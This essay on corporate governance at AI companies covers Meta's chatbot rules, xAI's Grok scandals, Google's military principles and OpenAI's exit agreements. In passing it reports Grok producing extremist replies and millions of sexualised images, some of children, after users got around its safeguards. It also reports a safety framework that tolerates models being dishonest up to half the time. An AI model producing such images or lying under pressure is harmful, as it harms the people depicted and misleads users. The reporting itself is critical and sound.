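Meta's many years of moderating users' posts may also have played a part. There are good reasons to leave up a lot of unpleasant speech by users, but Evelyn Douek, who studies content moderation at Stanford Law School, pointed out in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. Reviewers who applied the standard for users' posts to Meta's own chatbots would have been much too lenient.

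Giving one reviewer the job of asking what the rule would do to a child, and the authority to reject it, would have helped more than adding a fifth signature, which would not have solved the problem. It would also have helped to ask whether Meta was willing to defend each rule in public, since it abandoned the passages on children as soon as a journalist asked about them.

A company without a controlling shareholder could have approved the same document. Zuckerberg's votes made more difference the following spring, when investors who wanted to link executives' pay to child safety could not win without his support.

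### What the privacy lawsuit reached

Shareholders sued Zuckerberg despite his majority. In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed with the FTC to get users' permission before sharing their data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, nevertheless obtained data on tens of millions of users. In 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion for violating the agreement, as Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) reports.

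Shareholders filed a derivative suit in Delaware in 2018. They accused Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to stop repeated privacy violations, and later of agreeing to the $5 billion settlement partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied the allegations. The plaintiffs originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

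The trial opened on 16 July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), it was the first trial of a duty-of-oversight claim since the Caremark ruling of 1996. The parties settled for $190 million after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to testify, and the court approved the settlement in April 2026.

The directors' insurers pay the money to Meta. The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for up to 30%, which would leave the company $133 million, less than 3% of the fine. Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors (Insurance Journal (2025)).

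The suit progressed as far as it did because the company had broken a specific agreement with a regulator, so the directors could not simply rely on the business judgment rule. PPC Land reported that the plaintiffs obtained 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg. The suit therefore brought considerable scrutiny to someone whom no shareholder vote can remove. But it took almost eight years, produced no ruling on whether the directors had failed in their duty, and left Zuckerberg's control unchanged.

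A similar suit over the chatbot rules would be much harder to win, because a judge might well treat allowing harmful but lawful conversations as a business decision. The directors would be in a weaker position if the problem recurred, because they could hardly deny knowing about the warnings from the FTC and the attorneys general.

At SpaceX, even the privacy suit would probably have failed at the start. According to Wallstreetcn's *SpaceX IPO Plants a "Corporate Governance Time Bomb"* (2026), a shareholder needs $52.5 billion of stock to bring a derivative suit there. An investor in Anthropic needs $2 million of stock to enforce the company's balancing duty. SpaceX also requires arbitration for many shareholder claims and bars class actions (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Bruce Herbert, an investment manager who has challenged Musk at Tesla, said the arrangement "closes the voting door,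 the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously" (Sen, Kerber and McGee).

Despite these terms, SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *SpaceX stock soars 19% on first day of trading*.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment ...". Nevada law requires such companies to assess their impact every year and publish a report, as The Decoder noted at the time.

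By 9 May 2024, xAI had dropped its PBC status in its corporate filings without announcing the change. The public found out more than a year later, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology discovered the records and CNBC reported on them. xAI had never published an impact report, according to Dailymotion's summary of CNBC's story. Musk's lawyer, apparently unaware of the change, was still describing xAI as a PBC in May 2025, in the lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. xAI did not respond to questions about the change.

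The nonprofit accused xAI of using its PBC status for publicity. That may be right, though a company can have more ordinary reasons for simplifying its legal form. Dropping the status probably removed very little protection, because only a PBC's stockholders can enforce its duties, and Musk controlled xAI. The change matters more as evidence of how easily a founder can drop such a commitment. Unlike OpenAI, xAI was not controlled by a charity, so it did not have to satisfy any attorney general first.

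### Grok's failures in 2025 and xAI's safety framework

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on X, where anyone can see its mistakes. In May 2025 it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

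Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

In August 2025 xAI published its Risk Management Framework, about three months after its own deadline. The framework dealt mainly with cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and weapons that could cause mass casualties. Before releasing a model, xAI wanted the model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. It also wanted the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The first threshold is at least moderately demanding, but the second would allow a model that lies in 49% of cases. Neither threshold covered sexual images, which caused xAI's next and largest scandal.

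### The image scandal

xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images in December 2025, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. People on X soon found that they could post a photograph of someone and have Grok undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in little more than a week, including 23,000 that showed children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives these figures from the states' complaints.

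*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. xAI then restricted the tools to paying users, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". In mid-January, xAI said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing. Virginia alleges that people could still do this through Grok's separate app and website.

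California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January, and Baltimore sued in March. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November and New Mexico on 1 December, all under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to attract users with sexual content, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It also says that Grok's published instructions included a direction to "assume good intent" and a statement that the word "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor.

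xAI replied to the Virginia and Oregon suits under its new name. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", said that "bad actors" had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards, and said it had promptly strengthened them (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). In July it had sued a user whom it accused of making abuse images with Grok.

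If the estimate of 3 million images is even roughly right, a few determined offenders cannot have produced most of them, though some users surely worked hard to defeat the safeguards.

The most important allegation about governance comes from New Mexico, which is suing Musk personally and alleges that he and his companies ignored warnings from staff, as MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports. If this is true, the warnings reached the companies' leaders, who carried on anyway. However, the state's announcement does not give dates for the warnings, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), and no court has ruled on the claim.

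New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each image as one violation and found 100, the penalty would be $500,000, a negligible sum for SpaceX. The states also demand that the companies give up their profits and change the product, which could cost them much more.

### The case for founder control

The best argument for founder control is that a founder can do the right thing without fear of being removed. If Zuckerberg or Musk became convinced that a model was dangerous, he could stop it the same day and keep it off the market for a year. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats within days, whereas nobody can force Musk out. Supporters add that one person can decide faster than a divided board, and that everybody knows whom to blame if things go wrong.

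A controlling founder can act quickly, but that didn't help much in these cases. Musk could have switched off Grok's image editing as soon as the first complaints arrived. Instead, xAI began by charging for it and took weeks to bring the problem under control. The same control also lets a founder launch a product before anyone has had time to object.

Freedom from investors is valuable when investors push for speed. But at Meta's 2026 shareholder meeting, some investors asked for more attention to child safety, and Zuckerberg's votes ensured that they lost. At xAI, if the states are right, the pressure to attract users came from Musk. Voting control also doesn't remove the need for money. SpaceX committed more than three quarters of the proceeds of its listing before it sold any shares, partly to repay debts to xAI's investors, according to Fortune (2026).

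Having one accountable person, which seems the strongest of the three advantages, is useful only if someone can impose consequences on that person. New Mexico's decision to name Musk shows that the advantage has some substance, but shareholders can't vote out Zuckerberg or Musk. Insurers paid for the privacy settlement at Meta, and SpaceX's rules keep most shareholder claims out of court. That leaves governments, injured people, customers and staff, who can act against any company, whoever controls it.

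These episodes don't prove that either founder would mishandle a catastrophic risk. Musk has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for over a decade and may take them more seriously than he took the images. But outsiders have to rely on his judgement, and nobody inside SpaceX has the power to correct it.

Either founder could fix part of this without giving up control of the business. He could let only the outside shareholders elect two of the directors, put those two in charge of a safety committee, and promise not to use his own votes to remove them. They would still be a minority on the board, but the safety team could take a warning to someone other than the founder.

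## Google: ethics principles, councils and ethics staff

Since 2018 Google has published ethical principles, appointed an outside council, employed researchers to criticise its own technology and set up internal reviews. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but managers made most of the decisions described here.

### The AI Principles of 2018

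Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and some resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google decided not to renew the contract, and AP reported that it published its AI Principles days later.

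Seven of the principles were objectives, such as "Be socially beneficial" and "Be accountable to people", which are too broad to settle an argument about a particular contract. In a separate list, Google said it would not pursue weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, or technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, according to Digital Trends.

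Google gave up some business partly because of its AI principles. In October 2018 it dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive. That December, Google's cloud division announced that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions.

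Giving up Maven was much cheaper for Google. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that the contract was worth a few million dollars and that the data company Palantir took over the project. The protest changed what Google did but didn't prevent the Pentagon from getting its software.

### An outside council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying that it "can't function as we wanted".

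The council's design was weak, though people remember it for the row over its members. It could only give advice, and it was to meet four times a year, far too rarely to keep up with a company of Google's size. If it had survived, Google could have cited it as evidence of oversight whenever anyone asked.

### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside academics on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It discussed the energy the models consume, the biases they pick up from their training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

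Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet certain conditions. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also criticised an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that the company's diversity work was pointless. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, defended the decision, saying that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had submitted it a day before the deadline although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of the team replied that reviewers regularly approved other papers at equally short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Pichai apologised for the way the episode had led some staff to question their place at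 the company.

Mitchell then used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February, alleging that she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Google later changed its procedure for reviewing research papers and put all its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak.

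Google may have had a fair complaint about the search of the emails, and a company can reasonably check its researchers' papers for errors. But the managers who judged this paper were also responsible for the technology it criticised. An ethics researcher who needs their permission to publish can't do much to warn the public about that technology, and colleagues who watched Gebru leave had reason to choose safer topics.

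### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. As part of the deal, it promised not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named publicly. DeepMind's founders later spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, so that Google's commercial interests would not control the most powerful AI they might build. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement, the Wall Street Journal reported that May.

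Google's refusal was understandable because it was covering DeepMind's losses of more than £400 million a year and would have been paying for technology it did not control. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, now builds the Gemini models, which are central to Google's business.

Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who led the negotiations, came to prefer influence from inside the company. He has said that such a board would probably make the wrong decision "when it came to the crunch". Alex Turner (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind until he resigned that year, replies in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that an executive faces the same decision with worse incentives, because he owns shares and has colleagues he doesn't want to let down.

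Legal independence might not have protected DeepMind for long. OpenAI's nonprofit board was legally independent in 2023 and still could not hold out against the company's staff and Microsoft, and DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers. But an independent board could at least have refused a contract in its own name, and Google would have had to argue with it.

### Google removes the weapons pledge

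On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained why in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it, guided by values such as freedom and equality (Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). They wrote that companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that supports national security.

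In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language. Olson, in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, called the old pledge one of the company's most important ethical stances.

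There is a respectable case for an American company to help defend democracies, and some of the staff who opposed the change would probably accept work on missile defence. The new method of review is harder to defend than the change of policy. Reviewers used to have to reject a product if they found it was a weapon, but now they have to weigh its benefits against its harms. Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice-president, told staff in January 2026 that the "north star" was whether the benefits "substantially exceed the risks", according to a Claw Times summary of a Business Insider report. National security is a large enough benefit to outweigh almost any harm, so a manager who wants a contract can nearly always justify it.

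Hassabis has since told employees that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner points out that this can't be true if Google removed the prohibitions.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

Google's review process still stopped one military project after the company dropped the pledge. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal was among those selected. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) found that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially attributed it to a lack of resources.

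Two months later Google accepted a much broader arrangement. On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a contract for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on its classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

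Google's contract with the Pentagon for classified projects states that the AI system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google also cannot see what happens on the classified networks. The government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety filters, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks Google would have to comply. He also thinks Google's terms are weaker than those OpenAI accepted. Anthropic refused similar terms.

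Google called the contract "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and said it still believed that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or unsupervised weapons. But it's hard to see how a reviewer could apply the company's benefits-and-risks test to the contract, because nobody at Google will know what the uses are. The drone contest was easier to assess because the product's purpose was clear from its name.

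Turner had spent two months trying to prevent this. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, that could delay a contract by up to ten days. Pichai could have overruled the body, but the company would then have had to disclose the override in a yearly report to all its AI staff. Abolishing the body would have required advance notice and a list of the problems it had found. Turner says that Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal and that they never sent back an assessment.

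Turner also hoped for help from Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner found no sign that he had threatened to resign over Google's own contract. Dean left in August 2026, and there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason. Fortune reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the same month.

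### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

About 4,000 employees signed the Maven petition, whereas the 2026 letter had gathered roughly 1,000 signatures a week after the deal. Many staff didn't know about the contract, because Google never announced it internally. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), the engineer Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that Google had since shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. Google also had much more to lose by refusing, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic.

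Resignations have continued. A director left in June over the military contracts (Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, left in October and urged colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, also left and told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate both for military AI and for the safe development of superintelligence. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, offers staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation (王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

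DeepMind's British staff are trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. They voted 98% in favour, and want Google to restore the weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body (The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*). In May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. A union official accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted "in good faith from the outset" (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)).

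By December the organisers expected a vote soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that they want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Winning the vote would not be enough to secure that right, because British law obliges an employer in Google's position to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to bargain over anything else, including weapons.

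### Who can stop a Gemini release

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current system. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of new models. Products built on those models go through separate reviews, including central checks by risk experts. The AGI Futures Council sits above these reviews and makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. Its members are senior managers and members of Alphabet's board.

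The forum can approve releases, which is more power than the 2019 council ever had. But the report does not identify the forum's members or describe any way for it to resist the chief executive. If it rejected a model that Pichai wanted to release, he could presumably overrule it. Alphabet's board could overrule him in turn, and Page and Brin have the votes to replace the board. Directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, so a researcher's warning can reach the board if a manager puts it on the agenda, but nobody outside Alphabet has a vote at any stage.

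### What ethics staff say about their work

Google's troubles might just reflect its particular managers, but interviews with ethics staff across the industry describe much the same problems.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at technology companies. They concluded from interviews and fieldwork that these employees work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can resolve ethical questions themselves, that every problem has a technical fix, and that the market limits what a company can do. Companies therefore tend to handle ethics with checklists or software tools, and rarely decide against building something on ethical grounds.

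Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Most of the organisations acted on ethical problems only after something had gone wrong, often once the press had reported it. Many people did ethics work on top of their official jobs, and their employers judged them by measures such as revenue or user growth, which don't count prevented harms.

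*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 25 people responsible for AI ethics, found that company policies often had little connection with practice. Ethics staff had no formal authority over products, so they had to persuade each team separately, usually when it was rushing to launch. Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships they had built. Raising a problem was a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups. Gebru's departure closely fits this description, as does Google's decision in 2024 to split up the Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed projects against the AI Principles.

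Engineers outside ethics teams have similar difficulties. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023). Even those with well-paid, secure jobs often could not get their concerns resolved. *It's about Power* recommended helping workers organise, since most could already recognise an ethical problem.

*Minimum Viable Ethics*, a 2024 study by Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer, asked 26 AI ethics professionals what works in practice. They made progress by presenting ethical problems as product defects or future legal risks. Harms that are neither illegal nor bad for product quality get little attention under this approach. For example, a military customer who wants an accurate targeting system would not consider the harm it does a quality defect.

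These samples are small, and people frustrated with their employers may be more willing to give interviews, so the studies can't show how often ethics staff succeed. But they cover many companies over several years, and they all find that ethics staff usually have responsibility without authority.

### Microsoft's central office

Microsoft gave its ethics work a firmer structure. Its Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes rules that product teams must follow and reviews sensitive uses of AI. In 2022, as part of that work, Microsoft withdrew a feature that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces.

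Microsoft also had a separate Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the rules. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated this team during wider layoffs. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and had shrunk to seven before it was eliminated. In a recorded meeting about the earlier cut, a Microsoft vice-president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it was still increasing its investment in responsible AI, and that the central office and specialists in the product teams remained.

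Both accounts can be true. A central office with binding rules is harder to ignore than a team of advisers, and moving specialists into product teams puts them closer to the decisions. But those specialists then report to the managers whose launches they might delay. The company also cut its independent advisers just as it was rushing to release the most important technology it had bought in years.

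### Ethics washing, or something to hold the company to

"Ethics washing" means using the language and institutions of ethics to look responsible and delay regulation without changing what a company does. It resembles symbolic compliance, except that the company feigns a moral commitment rather than obedience to a rule. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 after helping to write the European Union's AI ethics guidelines. He complained that industry representatives had got the "red lines", including one against autonomous weapons, softened into concerns.

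Defenders of public principles reply that publishing a promise gives a company's critics something to use against it. In 2024, DeepMind employees who objected to Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government wrote that they wanted to ensure "that Google's AI Principles are upheld" (TIME). Google responded that the contract was not for sensitive military work. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in 2025 of breaking its safety commitments by publishing its report on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

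Google's record supports the defenders' view of the 2018 list of prohibitions. The list helped keep the company out of at least one very large contract, and Google accepted a good deal of bad publicity to delete it, which would have been pointless if the list had not constrained the company. The charge of ethics washing fits the outside council much better, and it also fits the later claim that the principles had not changed.

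The prohibitions were useful because they were specific enough for an ordinary employee to notice a breach. But Google could delete them at any time without asking or warning anyone, and its staff learned that the weapons pledge was gone at the same time as the public. OpenAI, by contrast, has to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before its nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission.

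## Staff who raise concerns: OpenAI's exit agreements and after

Employees are often the first to notice that a company is taking a dangerous risk. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after a journalist revealed it, and California has since given some AI staff legal protection. But developers and their employees still disagree about what employees may tell outsiders. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

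### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Employees earn, or "vest", such units gradually, typically over four years, and normally keep the vested ones after resigning. Under OpenAI's paperwork, however, departing employees had to sign a "general release", giving up any legal claims against the company, or risk losing their vested units.

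The release also contained a promise never to criticise OpenAI, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed these terms in May 2024. She wrote that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose equity "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The secrecy clause kept the other terms hidden, because people who had signed could not warn their colleagues. The arrangement became known partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 without signing and said so publicly. He expected refusing to cost his family about 85% of its net worth.

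Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then reported that Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers that gave OpenAI these powers. This doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many documents without studying them. But some managers did know before the story broke. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo quoted by Windows Central: "the team did catch this ~month ago".

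On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The exception was agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Confidentiality duties stayed in force, so those released could criticise OpenAI but could not publish internal documents to support their criticism.

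### What a departing employee stood to lose

Suppose an engineer joined OpenAI when investors valued it at $29 billion and received units worth $2 million, vesting evenly over four years. If the engineer left after two years, when the company was worth $80 billion, half the units would have vested. That half would have been worth $1 million at the old valuation and about $2.8 million at the new one, ignoring dilution from new shares.

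OpenAI said it never carried out the threat, but the threat could still pressure people to sign. If the engineer thought there was only a one in ten chance of losing the units, the expected cost of refusing was still $280,000. Signing had no immediate downside, and most people leaving a job have no plans to denounce their employer. They would notice what they had given up only if they later saw something that worried them.

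The company could also apply pressure by controlling who could sell their units. Staff could sell only in sales that it arranged, and the documents Piper published allowed it to exclude former employees, who would then have no way to turn their units into cash.

### The departures of 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team.

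Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November, gave no safety reason for leaving and expressed confidence in the company. But Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) reports. He also complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman replied publicly to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety and was committed to doing it.

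OpenAI would have been hard to hold to its promise even if everyone had acted in good faith. The company had published no yearly schedule, so it could always say that most of the computing power was still to come. The promise was also for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be little more than 1% of the total four years later.

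Kokotajlo said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had gone. He suspected that many shared his view, but said he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left that October and gave limits on publishing as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

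Researchers with different jobs made similar complaints about publishing and resources, which is better evidence than the number of departures. People leave successful startups for many reasons, and Leike went straight to a competitor, Anthropic.

OpenAI also dismissed two safety researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the leak was a document on safety planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive (discussed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*). He says OpenAI's real grievance was a memo he had sent to board members criticising the company's security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

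### The call for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Several signed anonymously. VentureBeat reprinted the full text, which asks AI companies to accept four principles:

- They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
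- They will let current and former staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They will allow staff to discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies found the last principle hardest to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed. The signatories tried to limit this by agreeing that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel first, if one exists.

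Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but the signatories were objecting to confidentiality agreements that, by their account, prevented them from saying more. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

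### Why whistleblower law misses lawful dangers

American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, mostly for people who report that their employer has broken the law. California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a violation of a statute or regulation to the authorities or a manager. Federal laws cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud and nuclear safety.

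A researcher who thinks a new model could help someone make a biological weapon may have no violation to report. In 2024 no American law required a developer to test for this risk, so releasing the model untested would have been legal. Directors' duty of oversight also does not cover dangerous conduct that is legal.

Lawmakers already had a broader model in the rules for federal civil servants, who can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. California adapted this model for AI companies in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The act took effect in January 2026 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In the European Union, the existing whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A US Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act,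 which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
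| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law on AI, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer |
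| Remedy | A lawsuit, a temporary court order against the retaliation, and legal fees if the employee wins | Remedies under national law, with the employer having to justify its action | A complaint to the Labor Department and then a lawsuit, for reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 strongly protects the employees it covers. An employee who sues has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report is also illegal, so OpenAI could not bring back its old exit terms for such reports.

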